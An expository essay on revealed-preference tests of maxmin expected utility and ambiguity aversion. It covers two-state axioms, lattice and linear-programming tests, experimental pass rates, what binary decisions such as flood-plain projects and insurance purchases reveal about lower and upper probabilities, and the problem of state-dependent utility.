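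For two states, Chambers and colleagues found the exact condition under which a record fits maxmin with some concave utility function. They call it the *Strong Axiom of Revealed Maxmin Expected Utility*. It combines many first-order conditions in such a way that everything the observer doesn't know drops out:

1. Take any list of pairs of payoffs from the record, with the larger payoff first in each pair. The two payoffs in a pair may come from different states and different occasions. Because utility is concave, marginal utility at the first payoff is no higher than at the second.
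2. Keep only *balanced* lists, in which each occasion appears as often in first place as in second. An extra dollar of budget may be worth more to the person on one occasion than on another, and balance cancels this unknown. Echenique describes the procedure as mixing and matching pairs from different observations.
3. Keep only lists in which state 1 also appears as often in first place as in second. If the person has a single prior, its probabilities now cancel too.
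4. For each pair, divide the price of the first payoff by the price of the second, and multiply the results together.

If the person has a single prior, the product can't exceed 1 for any such list. Otherwise she would, on balance, buy more where payoffs are expensive, even after allowing for the probabilities. Echenique and Kota Saito proved earlier that this condition is also sufficient for expected utility with risk aversion.

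Under maxmin, the probabilities may not cancel completely, because the person uses her upper probability of state 1 for some acts and her lower probability for others. Leave hedged acts aside for the moment, and look only at the acts that pay less in state 1. Let n be the number of times their state 1 payoffs appear in first place minus the number of times they appear in second place. If A = a/(1 − a) denotes the odds of state 1 under its lower probability, the first-order conditions imply that

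product of the price ratios ≤ (B/A)ⁿ.

Since B is at least as large as A, the right-hand side is at most 1 when n is zero or negative. The Strong Axiom therefore applies the limit of 1 only to lists where n is zero or negative. For a hedged act, the minimizing prior could lie anywhere between the two extremes, so the full axiom counts the act's state 1 payoffs in whichever way makes the limit looser.

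The example of (1, 3) and (30, 10) gives the pairs 3 > 1 and 30 > 10. Both occasions are balanced, state 1 appears once in each place, and n is −1. Each price ratio is 0.6/0.4, so their product is 2.25, which violates the axiom.

When n is positive, the product can exceed 1 without violating maxmin, but a product above 1 rules out a single prior. Chambers and colleagues recommend the theorem to experimenters because it shows which choices are consistent with maxmin but not with expected utility. The inequality also limits how narrow the prior set can be. If a list with n = 1 has a product of 2, the odds of state 1 under the upper probability must be at least twice the odds under the lower one.

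*Decision Making under Uncertainty* (Echenique, Imai and Saito, 2021) gives an equivalent test that doesn't require checking every list by hand. The test looks for a marginal utility for every payoff, a value of money for every occasion, and an upper and a lower probability, all positive, that together satisfy the first-order conditions. These unknowns are multiplied together, so taking logarithms makes the conditions linear, and a linear program can then find a solution or establish that there isn't one. Both papers use the program as a test, and a solution gives just one prior set and one utility function that fit. To learn the range of possible upper probabilities, an observer could run the program twice more, once to maximize the logarithm of B and once to minimize it.

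### Why a third state makes the problem harder

Chambers and colleagues name two simplifications their theorem relies on. First, with two states, a prior set has only two extreme members, and the observer can tell which one applies by checking which state pays less. Second, the observer can set one state's weight to 1 and track only the other's weight, and the extreme priors remain extreme.

With three states, the minimizing prior can depend on the utility function. Suppose the corners of a person's prior set are (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), (0.2, 0.5, 0.3) and (0.3, 0.2, 0.5), and she holds an act that pays $0, $100 and $20. If her utility is linear in money, her expected utilities under the three corners are 34, 56 and 30, so the third corner gives the minimum. If instead her utility is the square root of the payoff, rescaled so that $100 is still worth 100, then $20 is worth about 45. The expected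 utilities become about 39, 63 and 42, and the first corner gives the minimum. An observer who doesn't know her utility function therefore doesn't know which prior to use in the first-order condition. Trying every possible assignment of priors to acts quickly becomes impractical as the record grows.

The difficulty disappears for some prior sets. If the set consists of all priors that give each of three states a probability between 0.2 and 0.5, the minimizing prior for any act that pays least in state 1 and most in state 2 is (0.5, 0.2, 0.3), whatever the size of the payoffs. This set fits a model called *Choquet expected utility with ambiguity aversion*, in which lower probabilities describe the prior set completely and the ranking of the states by payoff is enough to find a minimizing prior. The model is equivalent to maxmin when there are two states, but with three or more it is a special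 case that excludes sets such as the triangle in the previous paragraph.

### Other ways of running the test

In 2012, Bayer and co-authors searched a grid of candidate prior sets. Once a candidate is fixed, the remaining unknowns enter the inequalities linearly, so a computer can check each candidate in turn. The record fits maxmin if any candidate passes, but if they all fail, a prior set between the grid points might still pass. Chambers and colleagues object that the method therefore can't give a conclusive test. However, the candidates that pass roughly map the identified set, which an ordinary pass-or-fail test doesn't do.

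In *An Efficient Revealed Preference Test for the Maxmin Expected Utility Model* (2020), Demuynck and Staner replaced the grid with a test that a computer can run efficiently. Their later paper, *A Revealed Preference Test for Choquet and Max-Min Expected Utility* (2024), covers Choquet expected utility with ambiguity aversion and assumes no particular formula for utility. Its test is fast even with many observations, provided there are not too many states. Three states can be ranked in 6 ways and ten states in more than 3 million, which suggests why the number of states matters.

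The tests by Chambers and colleagues and Echenique and colleagues assume that the person is not risk-seeking. The *lattice method* of Polisson, Quah and Renou (2017; journal version 2020) drops this assumption. The observer lists every payoff in the record, adds zero, and forms all the acts whose payoffs come from this list. The observer can then check this finite lattice instead of the infinite budget, because if the chosen acts are better than the affordable acts on the lattice, some increasing utility function makes them better than everything else the person could have afforded.

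In the example above, (3, 1) is on the lattice and would have cost less than (1, 3) on the first occasion. A person with maxmin preferences can prefer (1, 3) only if 1 − b > a. On the second occasion, (10, 30) would have cost less than (30, 10), so her choice requires a > 1 − b. These conditions contradict each other whether or not she is risk-averse, so maxmin cannot explain her choices even without the assumption of concavity.

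When the probabilities are known, the lattice method gives inequalities that are linear in the utilities. When the probabilities are unknown, each inequality is a sum of products of two unknowns, and taking logarithms no longer makes it linear. Echenique and colleagues point out that this makes the method hard to implement even for expected utility with one unknown prior. Polisson and colleagues applied the method to a 2007 experiment in which subjects knew the probabilities.

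| Procedure | Main assumptions | What the computer does | What a result leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong Axiom (Chambers and colleagues) | Two states, concave utility | Solves one linear program | Which other prior sets fit, unless the observer runs further programs |
| Grid search (Bayer and co-authors) | A finite list of candidate priors | Checks each candidate | Whether sets between the grid points fit |
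| Lattice method (Polisson and colleagues) | Increasing utility, possibly risk-seeking | Compares choices with a finite lattice of acts | Unknown priors, which are costly to search for |
| Choquet test (Demuynck and Staner) | Few states, no formula for utility | Tests the special case of maxmin | Whether maxmin sets outside the special case fit |

### What the experiments found

John Hey and Noemi Pace ran an experiment that suits the two-state test. They used a Bingo Blower, a glass-sided box in which a fan keeps balls of three colours in motion. The subjects could see the balls but not count them accurately enough to calculate the probabilities. Each of the 129 subjects answered 76 questions about how to divide 50 tokens between two bets at varying rates of exchange. Some questions set one colour against another, and the rest set one colour against the other two together. Chambers and colleagues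 applied the Strong Axiom to each subject, separately for each of the six types of question:

| Bets | Number of questions | Subjects whose choices fit maxmin |
|---|---|---|
| Colour 2 or colour 3 | 14 | 5.4% |
| Colour 3 or colour 1 | 15 | 3.1% |
| Colour 1 or colour 2 | 12 | 7.0% |
| Colour 1 or the other two | 9 | 7.8% |
| Colour 2 or the other two | 14 | 3.9% |
| Colour 3 or the other two | 12 | 5.4% |

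These figures are generous because a subject could pass with a different prior set and utility function for each type of question. If one prior set had to fit all 76 answers, the pass rate would be at most 3.1%. Expected utility is a special case of maxmin, so its pass rate is no higher. Chambers and colleagues call the finding preliminary and present it mainly as an illustration of their method.

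Echenique and colleagues then designed an experiment for this purpose. They recruited 127 students at the University of California, Irvine, and 764 members of a survey panel of the general US population. From the panel, they mainly analysed the 501 members who used a desktop or laptop, because the task was hard to follow on a small screen. Participants divided 100 tokens between two events at 20 budgets. The students did this twice, betting once on the colour of a chip from a bag of 30 red, yellow and blue chips in unknown proportions, and once on whether a simulated stock price would rise sharply, fall sharply or stay within a range. The panel bet only on the stock price.

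Half of the budgets set state 1 against states 2 and 3 together, and the other half set states 1 and 2 together against state 3. Each choice involves two events, so the observer knows which extreme probability applies, but the probabilities for the two halves must be compatible. For instance, the upper probability of state 1 can't exceed that of "state 1 or state 2". The researchers could therefore test maxmin with three underlying states while avoiding the difficulty that three-state acts create.

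| Share of participants whose choices fit | Students, stock | Students, chips | Panel, stock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some utility function over acts | 58.3% | 66.9% | 44.3% |
| Expected utility with one prior | 0% | 1.6% | 1.8% |
| Maxmin | 0% | 1.6% | 2.0% |

The difference between 1.8% and 2.0% is one person, the only one in the study whose choices fit maxmin but not expected utility. Each half of this person's record fits a single prior when taken separately, since the pass rates for each half are the same under both theories. More than one prior is needed only to fit the two halves together.

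For about 90% of the students, the share of the payoff bought in an event tended to fall as its relative price rose, as both theories predict, so the participants were not choosing at random. But their responses to prices did not have the pattern that either theory requires. Some students made the same kind of mistake as the person who chose (1, 3) and (30, 10). They bought more of the more expensive payoff, once when it was the first and once when it was the second. In the stock task, 27% of the students did this in one half of the budgets and 19% in the other half. Those choices can't fit maxmin with any increasing utility function. For the other students, the failure might be due at least partly to the assumption of risk aversion.

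The same people also answered questions about two urns like Ellsberg's. 44% of the students and 26% of the panel preferred the urn with known proportions even when the bet on the unknown urn paid slightly more. Maxmin was meant to explain this behaviour. Yet the answers were only weakly related to how far a participant's budget choices were from expected utility, and in the panel, people who were close to expected utility were not necessarily less averse to the unknown urn. An observer who saw only the urn answers would conclude that many of these people had a prior set containing more than one prior, but almost none of them had a prior set that fit once the budget choices were added.

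Demuynck and Staner also ran their tests on two existing experimental datasets and compared how well maxmin and expected utility fit them. This comparison is more informative than maxmin's pass rate alone, because only records that fit maxmin but not expected utility are evidence for multiple priors.

### Failed tests, mistakes and approximate fit

When a record fails the test, the identified set is empty. Even the set of all priors is ruled out, so the failure is not a sign that the person is extremely uncertain and has a very large prior set. Somebody with the set of all priors would consider only her lowest payoff, so she would always hedge. To recover anything about the person's beliefs, the observer must give up an assumption. The person may not use maxmin, she may like risk in some situations, her priors may have changed between choices, or she may have made mistakes.

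The usual defence of the theory is that people make mistakes. Nobody moves a slider to exactly the right position 20 times in a row, and a single slip can be enough to fail an exact test. The data from Echenique and colleagues contain some evidence of noise. The students faced the same budgets in both tasks, but only about three-quarters of them made positively correlated choices across the two, and the correlation was statistically significant for 36% of that group. Different beliefs about stocks and chips could also explain this.

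Echenique and colleagues suppose that the person misperceives prices, so they multiply each price by an error. Their measure, *minimal e*, is the smallest e for which the record fits when the error in the relative price of two states can vary between occasions by a factor of at most 1 + e. It is zero if the record fits exactly. In the example of (1, 3) and (30, 10), the relative price of state 1 rose from 2/3 to 3/2, but maxmin requires that it didn't rise. The person must have misjudged the change by a factor of at least 2.25, so minimal e is 1.25.

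The average values in the experiment were larger than this in every task:

| Average minimal e | Students, stock | Students, chips | Panel, stock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected utility with one prior | 1.507 | 1.309 | 1.610 |
| Maxmin | 1.495 | 1.304 | 1.603 |

An average of 1.5 means that relative prices would have to be off by a factor of 2.5 between some pair of occasions, which is too large an error to be a slip of the slider. The measure depends on the worst pair, so one careless answer could produce a high value in an otherwise consistent record. But carelessness doesn't explain why maxmin barely improves on expected utility. If people usually followed maxmin and sometimes slipped, allowing for several priors should have reduced the errors needed to fit their choices by more than 1%. Echenique and colleagues conclude that the participants' beliefs may have varied with the act they were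 considering, but not in the pessimistic way that maxmin requires.

Most records came much closer to fitting some utility function over acts. The researchers measured this with Afriat's *efficiency index*, which shows how far the observer must shrink the budgets to remove the contradictions. The averages were between 0.97 and 0.99, where 1 means no shrinking. The index and minimal e are on different scales, so they can't be compared directly. Polisson and colleagues show how to calculate an efficiency index for a particular model of choice, which would put different theories on the same scale.

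Allowing for errors makes the identified set non-empty again, but its size now depends on how much error the observer allows. In the two-choice example, assume that the errors in the relative price average out over the two occasions. Without some such assumption, a constant misperception of prices would look like a different prior. If e is 1.25, the only prior that fits gives state 1 a probability of 0.5. If the observer allows e to be as high as 3, every interval between 0.43 and 0.57 fits, and so does every single prior in that range. The extra width comes entirely from the observer's tolerance, so a wide range of fitting prior sets is weak evidence that the person has more than one prior.

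### How much a pass is worth

A theory can also pass because the test was easy. Any single choice with positive payoffs fits maxmin, and even expected utility, because the observer can choose the probabilities. Two choices are only slightly more demanding. Suppose the normalized price of state 1 is 0.4 on one occasion and 0.6 on another, and the second budget is so much larger that every payoff chosen from it exceeds every payoff chosen from the first. The record then fails only if the person buys more in state 2 on the first occasion and more in state 1 on the second. Someone who tossed a coin each time to decide which state should pay more would pass three times out of four.

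The *power* of a test is the probability that it detects behaviour that doesn't follow the theory, and researchers usually estimate it by simulating random choices. Echenique and colleagues ran such simulations before their experiment and chose their 20 budgets to make the tests powerful. Besides pass rates and power, Polisson and colleagues report *predictive success*, which is the share of real records that pass minus the share of random records that would. If 80% of subjects pass a test that random choices pass 75% of the time, the theory has explained very little. A pass rate of 5% could be more impressive if random choices almost never passed.

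The test is harder to pass with more observations, which may be why the pass rate in Hey and Pace's data was highest for the type with 9 questions and lowest for the type with 15. But the number of choices alone isn't enough to judge a record. If the utility function can have kinks, a record of a hundred hedged acts cannot fail, while four choices with overlapping payoffs could violate the theory in many ways.

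## What do yes-or-no decisions reveal?

Few decisions outside a laboratory resemble dividing 100 tokens between two events. When a town council approves or rejects a building project, an observer sees a single choice between two options. We again assume that the observer knows the payoffs and that the decision maker values them linearly, but the decision maker no longer has a budget to divide.

Suppose a town is considering a project on a flood plain that gains 10 if there is no flood and loses 90 if there is one. If the probability of a flood is p, the expected payoff is 10(1 − p) − 90p, or 10 − 100p. Let a and b now be the lower and upper probabilities of a flood. The expected payoff is lowest at p = b, so a maxmin town values the project at 10 − 100b and doing nothing at 0. The town rejects the project, so b is at least 0.10. It then accepts a second project, which gains 25 without a flood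 and loses 75 with one. That project is worth 25 − 100b, so b is at most 0.25.

Neither decision limits a, except that a can't exceed b. A town that is sure the probability is 0.2 would have made both decisions, and so would a town that considers every probability from 0 to 0.2 possible. The observer has learned roughly the highest flood probability the town considers possible, but not whether the town has more than one prior.

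### One inequality per decision

When a maxmin decision maker chooses f over g, the observer learns only that f's worst expected payoff is at least as high as g's:

min over π in Π of π · f ≥ min over π in Π of π · g.

Different priors may minimize the two sides of the inequality, so it need not restrict any one prior. For example, suppose there are two states and a person prefers a bet that pays 1 in state 1 to a bet that pays 1 in state 2. If a and b now stand for the lowest and highest probabilities of state 1 in her prior set, the first bet is worth a and the second is worth 1 − b. Her choice shows that a + b is at least 1. This is consistent with any single prior of 0.5 or more, and also with the whole range from 0 to 1.

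The budget choices that Echenique surveys are more informative because the person turns down infinitely many acts with each choice. Li (2016) draws the same distinction in *Inverse Optimization of Convex Risk Functions*. A choice from a finite menu gives one pairwise comparison for each option turned down, whereas a choice from a convex set gives infinitely many comparisons.

When a menu has more than two options, some of the comparisons implied by a choice may add no information about the decision maker's priors. Delage and Li (2015), in *Minimizing risk exposure when the choice of a risk measure is ambiguous*, suggest asking an investor to choose among three investments. The first returns 5% for certain. The second loses 10% in a recession and returns 30% otherwise. The third has a 50% chance of losing 10% and a 50% chance of returning 30%, whether or not there is a recession. Their question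 gives a recession a 50% chance, but suppose we leave that open and let b be the investor's upper probability for it. The second investment is then worth 30 − 40b to her, and the third is worth 10. If she picks the third, b is at least 0.5. Her choice also implies that she prefers the third to a sure 5%, but this adds no information about her priors, because the third is worth 10 under any prior.

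When the alternative to a project is to do nothing, the town accepts the project only if its expected payoff is nonnegative under *every* prior in the town's set. An acceptance therefore lets the observer rule out the half-space of priors under which the expected payoff is negative. If the town rejects the project, the expected payoff is zero or negative under *at least one* prior in the set, but with more than two states, the observer doesn't know which one.

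So a no from a maxmin decision maker can mean that all her priors predict a loss or that one of them does. Other theories distinguish these cases. In *Accept & Reject Statement-Based Uncertainty Models* (Quaeghebeur, de Cooman and Hermans, 2012), a person can accept a gamble, reject it or leave it unresolved, perhaps for lack of information. Rejecting a gamble there means judging that accepting it would be unreasonable. A council may vote a project down because it has made that judgement or only because it lacks the confidence to proceed, and the minutes would record the same vote either way.

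### A largest set, but often no smallest

If several prior sets fit a record of two-option choices, the closed convex hull of their union fits too. For two such sets Π₁ and Π₂, V₁ and V₂ denote the values they give to acts, and V denotes the values under the combined set.

1. The worst expected payoff of an act over the union is the smaller of V₁ and V₂. Adding weighted averages and limits of priors does not lower it, so V(f) is the smaller of V₁(f) and V₂(f) for every act f.
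2. Take any recorded choice of f over g. Since both sets fit, V₁(f) ≥ V₁(g) and V₂(f) ≥ V₂(g). Both right-hand sides are at least V(g).
3. V(f) equals either V₁(f) or V₂(f), so V(f) ≥ V(g), and the combined set fits.

The argument also works for infinitely many sets if we replace the smaller value with the greatest lower bound. We can therefore combine all the sets that fit into one that also fits. It is the largest such set because it contains all the others. In the flood example, it contains every probability from 0 to 0.25.

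The proof uses weak preferences. If the observer knows that the town strictly preferred the second project to doing nothing, every prior in a fitting set must put the probability of a flood below 0.25. The combined set would include 0.25 itself, where the town is indifferent, so there is no largest fitting set. The proof also assumes the same payoffs for every prior set in the union, so it doesn't directly cover cases where the losses are unknown.

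Delage and Li proved this result in the language of finance. A *coherent risk measure* assigns to each financial position the negative of its worst expected payoff over some set of priors, so a larger set means higher measured risk. They show that if we take all the coherent risk measures that agree with a client's comparisons and assign to each position the highest risk that any of them gives it, the resulting measure also agrees with the comparisons. They use this measure to give advice, since an adviser who minimizes it will never put the client in a position that the client considers riskier than the best sure payoff on offer.

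That makes the largest set a cautious basis for advice but a poor guess at what the client believes. Suppose a third project would gain the town 15 without a flood and lose 85 with one. The adviser would use b = 0.25, value the project at −10 and advise against it, but the town would accept it if its own b were 0.12. The observer can predict only that the town values the project between −10 and 5.

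One person is more ambiguity-averse than another if she prefers a sure payment to an uncertain act whenever the other person does. *Single-crossing dominance* (2019) proves a related result for a class of preferences much wider than maxmin expected utility. If a person values each act at the lowest value that any preference in a group assigns to it, she is more ambiguity-averse than each member of the group, but no more ambiguity-averse than that requires. The largest set of priors that fits a record therefore belongs to the most ambiguity-averse person who could have made the recorded choices.

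There may not be a smallest prior set that fits the record. The flood record fits a town whose only prior is 0.10 and also a town whose only prior is 0.20, and no prior set is contained in both {0.10} and {0.20}. With unlimited budget choices there was a smallest set, because each choice showed that a particular prior was in Π, whereas the rejected project shows only that some prior in Π is 0.10 or higher.

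A set that lies between two fitting sets may not fit. In the example of the two bets, where a + b must be at least 1, the single prior 0.5 fits and so does the range from 0.2 to 0.8. The range from 0.2 to 0.5 lies between them but doesn't fit, because it makes the bet on state 1 worth 0.2 and the bet on state 2 worth 0.5. This can't happen when one option on every menu is a hedged act, such as doing nothing. Adding priors can then change a yes to a no but never the reverse, so any set between two fitting sets also fits. For the flood record, the fitting sets are exactly the ranges whose upper end is between 0.10 and 0.25.

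For these simpler records, the largest set is also easy to calculate. It contains every prior under which all the accepted options have nonnegative expected payoffs. To test a record, the observer checks that this set is not empty and that each rejected option has a zero or negative expected payoff under at least one prior in it.

The statistician Peter Walley based a theory of probability on the gambles a person accepts. Miranda's *A survey of the theory of coherent lower previsions* explains it with a contestant, Jack, who draws a ball from an urn. Jack would pay 5,000 euros for the first prize in this table and 4,000 for the second.

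| Prize | Green ball | Red ball | Black ball |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10,000 | 5,000 | 0 |
| Second | 0 | 5,000 | 9,000 |
| Third | 2,000 | 3,000 | 4,000 |

Jack should be willing to pay 2,800 for the third prize. At that price he would lose 800 on a green ball, gain 200 on a red one and gain 1,200 on a black one. A fifth of the second purchase, which he finds acceptable, would leave him with −800, 200 and 1,000. The third purchase is at least as good whatever the colour, so he should accept it too. Walley calls this inference the *natural extension* of Jack's earlier commitments, and no higher price follows from them. As with budget choices, this price is the lowest expected payoff over the largest set of priors that fits his commitments.

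To predict what Jack would pay for the third prize, an observer also needs an upper limit on its value to him. Paying 5,000 for the first prize implies that green is at least as likely as black under all his priors. The third prize therefore has an expected payoff of at most 3,000, and Jack's value for it lies between 2,800 and 3,000. His two acceptances nearly determine what he would pay for the third prize, even though they are consistent with very different prior sets. Jack could be certain that the ball is red or have no idea whether it is.

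### Why the lower probability stays hidden

Both of the town's projects amount to selling a contract that pays 100 if there is a flood. The first gives the town 10 in either state and takes away 100 in a flood, so the town would be selling the contract for 10. In the second, it would sell the same contract for 25. As Miranda explains, an event's upper probability is the lowest rate at which a person will bet against it, and its lower probability is the highest rate at which she will bet on it. The town's decisions put its minimum selling price between 10 and 25 but don't show what it would pay to buy the contract.

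In *Uncertainty aversion and the optimal choice of portfolio*, Dow and Werlang describe a range of prices at which an uncertainty-averse investor neither buys an asset nor sells it short. For the flood contract, the town's range runs from 100a to 100b. Decisions about building projects can reveal the top of this range but not the bottom.

More projects of the same kind would not help. If every option on every menu either pays less in a flood or is hedged, the town chooses exactly as someone whose only prior is b would, because its lower probability never enters the calculation. *Preference Identification* (2018) gives fairly general conditions under which enough binary choices let an observer approximate a person's preferences as closely as desired. No record of flood-plain projects, however long, would allow this, because towns with very different preferences would produce the same record.

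If floods vary in severity, these decisions may not reveal even the upper probability of a flood. Suppose a minor flood costs a project 20 and a major one costs it 100. The first project then pays 10 with no flood, −10 with a minor flood and −90 with a major one, and the second pays 25, 5 or −75. The town again rejects the first and accepts the second. The observer can now infer that the *highest expected damage* over the town's priors is between 10 and 25. The town may have rejected the first project because one of its priors gives a minor flood probability 0.5, or because one gives a major flood probability 0.1. The upper probability of a major flood is still at most 0.25. But one of the priors could make a minor flood certain, since the expected damage would be only 20, so the upper probability of a flood of either kind could be as high as 1.

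### When insurance tests the lower probability

To learn about a, the observer needs to see the town decide about a position that pays more in a flood. Insurance seems to be the obvious candidate. Suppose a contract costs 5 and pays 100 if there is a flood, and compare a buyer who has nothing at stake with a town that would otherwise lose 200:

| Position | Payoff if flood | Payoff if no flood | Lowest expected payoff |
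|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing at stake, no contract | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Nothing at stake, with contract | 95 | −5 | 100a − 5 |
| 200 at stake, no contract | −200 | 0 | −200b |
| 200 at stake, with contract | −105 | −5 | −100b − 5 |

The buyer with nothing at stake is betting on a flood, so her worst case is the lower flood probability, a, and she buys only if a is at least 0.05. The exposed town is worse off in a flood whether or not it buys the contract, so it evaluates both options at the upper probability, b, and buys if b is at least 0.05. A purchase at this price therefore gives a bound on the lower probability for the first buyer and on the upper probability for the town.

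This changes what the observer can learn beyond the two project decisions, which put b between 0.10 and 0.25. If the town has nothing else at stake and buys the contract, its lower probability is at least 0.05. If it declines in that case, its lower probability is at most 0.05 while its upper probability is at least 0.10, so it must have more than one prior. If the town has 200 at stake, the observer learns nothing new when it buys, and declining would contradict the earlier rejection.

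The projects themselves imply the same bounds in both cases. For a town with 200 at stake, the first project changes the value of its position from −200b to 10 − 300b. The difference is 10 − 100b, as before, because the project and the existing exposure both do worst in a flood.

With a smaller exposure, the contract tests a mixture of the two probabilities. A town that would lose 50 in a flood is worth −50b without the contract. With it, the town ends up with 45 in a flood and −5 otherwise, which is worth 50a − 5. It buys if the average of a and b is at least 0.05. More generally, if the town has L at stake and L is no more than 100, it buys when

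(1 − L/100) · a + (L/100) · b ≥ 0.05.

An observer who doesn't know L can't tell which combination of a and b the purchase has bounded.

An offer of protection can still reveal the lower probability of a town with a lot at stake, if it covers more than the town could lose. Suppose the town with 200 at stake buys two one-year contracts at 16 each. The next year, with the same stake and the same priors, it turns down a package of four at 14 each. The two contracts cover the loss exactly and leave the town with a sure −32, so the first decision shows that b is at least 0.16. Four contracts would leave it with 144 in a flood and −56 otherwise, a position worth 200a − 56. The town prefers to go without protection, which is worth −200b, so a + b is at most 0.28. Since b is at least 0.16, a is at most 0.12, and the town has more than one prior. An observer who ignored the town's exposure would conclude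 that a is at least 0.16 from the first decision and at most 0.14 from the second, and would wrongly reject maxmin.

*Single-crossing dominance* describes decision makers of this sort as having maxmin preferences with background risk, meaning that they apply the maxmin rule to the sum of an act and their own uncertain wealth. The paper notes that they can make choices that plain maxmin can't explain. The town's two insurance decisions are an example.

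### One decision at a time, or all together

An analyst who knows the decision maker's exposure also needs to know whether she takes it into account. A council's finance committee might judge an insurance contract as an investment on its own, and a town with 200 at stake would then behave like a buyer with nothing at stake. Economists call this *narrow bracketing*. Under *broad bracketing*, someone evaluates each option together with everything else she holds or is deciding about.

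*Arbitraging Narrow Bracketers* (2021) characterizes the preferences for which the two ways of choosing always lead to the same decisions. One example is a single prior with linear payoffs. Expected payoffs add up, so if a flood has probability p, a contract that costs 5 and pays 100 in a flood is worth 100p − 5 whatever else the town owns. With several priors, maxmin values don't always add up, because one position may cancel the uncertainty in another.

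The town would decide differently on both of its offers depending on whether it considered them separately or together. Selling the flood contract for 10, as in the first project, and buying it for 5 would together guarantee a gain of 5. Suppose that a is 0.02 and b is 0.20, and the town has nothing else at stake. A council that considers each offer separately values the first at −10 and the second at −3, so it declines both. If both offers are open at the same time, a council that considers them together accepts both. Declining both is therefore evidence of several priors only if the offers came at different times or the council considered them separately. A council that considered both together and still declined them could not be using maxmin, whatever its prior set.

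An observer can test for bracketing without knowing the preferences in advance, even though bracketing and preferences jointly determine choice and neither is directly observable. *Revealing Choice Bracketing* (2020) does this with an experiment in which subjects made several decisions that counted together. A narrow bracketer must prefer her choice in each part to every other option available in that part, while a broad bracketer must prefer the total of her choices to every other total she could have reached. The paper checks whether any consistent preferences satisfy each requirement. It also tests *partial-narrow bracketing*, in which people only partly account for the whole, and fewer subjects failed that test than either of the others.

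Partial bracketing would make it even harder to infer a town's prior set from its insurance decisions. Suppose a town with 200 at stake gives half the weight to the contract's value on its own, 100a − 5, and half to the improvement in its overall position, 100b − 5. It buys when the average of a and b is at least 0.05. A town that has only 50 at stake and takes all of it into account buys under the same condition.

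## What if the payoffs or the decision rule are also unknown?

When the town turned down a project that would gain 10 without a flood and lose 90 with one, the observer inferred that its upper probability of a flood, b, was at least 0.10. To infer this, the observer had to know the size of the loss and that the town follows maxmin. An observer reading old council minutes may know neither.

Suppose first that the loss is some unknown amount L. The rejection then shows that 10(1 − b) − Lb is zero or negative, so b is at least 10/(10 + L).

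| Loss in a flood | What the rejection implies |
|---|---|
| 90 | The upper probability is at least 0.1 |
| 990 | The upper probability is at least 0.01 |
| 9,990 | The upper probability is at least 0.001 |

A council that considers floods fairly common and moderately harmful would reject the project, and so would one that considers them very rare and ruinous.

Seeing more projects of this kind doesn't help much. Let D be the damage a flood would do, which is a project's payoff in a dry year minus its payoff in a flood. A project that gains g in a dry year is worth g − bD to the town. The town rejected a project with a gain of 10 and accepted one with a gain of 25, so if D was the same for both, bD is between 10 and 25. With enough projects the observer could find bD exactly, but would still not know b.

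Some outside knowledge of the damage narrows the range. If engineers put D between 100 and 200, then b is between 0.05 and 0.25. The observer can also compare two hazards without knowing D, as long as both would do the same damage. Suppose the town's decisions about other sites show that its highest expected damage from fire is between 40 and 50. The town's upper probability of a fire is then between 1.6 and 5 times its upper probability of a flood.

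A different kind of choice can measure D directly. Suppose the town would accept the damage in return for 1,000 paid only after a flood, but not for 900. This choice affects the town only if there is a flood, so the probability of a flood doesn't matter, provided that the town doesn't rule floods out. D is therefore between 900 and 1,000, and b is between 0.01 and 0.028. The calculation works only if a dollar is worth the same to the town after a flood, when the compensation arrives, as in a dry year, when the projects' gains arrive.

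### When the value of money depends on the state

A person has *state-dependent utility* if the value she places on a payoff depends on which state occurs. Tsakas (2025), in *Belief identification by proxy*, gives the example of a woman whose husband is paralysed by a neurological condition. He may recover within a year, and she would value extra money more if he did.

For simplicity, suppose she has a single prior and values money linearly within each state. In the preprint, Tsakas (2023) imagines that she is indifferent about buying a policy that costs $10,000 and pays $100,000 if her husband remains paralysed. Buying it would leave her $10,000 poorer if he recovers and $90,000 richer if he doesn't. If a dollar is worth the same to her in both states, her indifference implies she gives recovery a probability of 0.9. But if a dollar is worth 81 times as much to her when he recovers as when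 he doesn't, the probability is 0.1. Any other probability strictly between 0 and 1 would also fit, given some other ratio between the values of a dollar in the two states.

This problem would remain even if we knew how she ranked every possible act. Karni (2007), in *Bayesian Decision Theory and the Representation of Beliefs*, gives the general argument. Choose any positive number γ(s) for each state. Then

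π(s) · u(f(s)) = [π(s) · γ(s)] · [u(f(s)) / γ(s)].

The first brackets, rescaled to sum to one, form a new probability, and the second is a new utility function that depends on the state. The rescaling multiplies every act's expected utility by the same factor, so the ranking of acts doesn't change.

Savage's theory yields a unique probability only because it treats each payoff as equally good in every state. Karni points out that Savage's axioms do not imply this convention and that choices cannot test it. According to Tsakas, Savage admitted in a letter to Robert Aumann that the problem was serious, but said he was "willing to live with it until something better comes along".

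The convention even depends on the currency. *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility* (Baccelli, 2019) adapts an example in which the exchange rate varies with the state. Suppose a euro will be worth $1 in state 1 and $2 in state 2. An investor is indifferent between winning $1 in state 1 and winning $1 in state 2, which suggests that she considers the states equally likely. If the observer offers her bets in euros, she is indifferent between €2 in state 1 and €1 in state 2, which suggests a probability of 1/3 for state 1. Her preferences are the same in both cases, but an act that is hedged in dollars, paying the same amount in each state, pays different amounts in euros.

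An observer who only wants to predict more choices of the same kind can ignore this ambiguity, because every pair of probabilities and utilities that fits makes the same predictions. The ambiguity matters for using the probabilities for other purposes. In *State Dependent Utility and Ambiguity*, Mononen considers a government that wants more people to wear seat belts. If people think that only reckless drivers have accidents, information may change their behaviour, but if they find the belts uncomfortable, a better design would help more.

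In Karni's example, a boat owner pays her skipper according to where he finishes in a race. The skipper also cares about winning for its own sake, but she doesn't know this and can't detect it from his choices. She therefore attributes the wrong probabilities to him. Her contract still works, though, because her errors about his probabilities and utilities cancel out. When one of the three boats withdraws, she updates those probabilities and offers him a new contract meant to make him train hard. Karni shows that he may accept it but train lightly.

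### Ways to separate probability from value

One remedy is to ask hypothetical questions. In 1983 Karni and co-authors proposed using a person's preferences under probabilities that the observer specifies. We could ask the wife how many dollars in the bad state would compensate her for losing a dollar in the good one if her husband's chance of recovery were one half. If she says 81, her actual insurance decision implies a probability of 0.1. This assumes that she can predict what she would choose if she held different beliefs. *Do bets reveal beliefs?* (Baccelli 2015) sets out a broader strategy for several kinds of state-dependence, but it also requires preferences beyond those revealed by actual choices.

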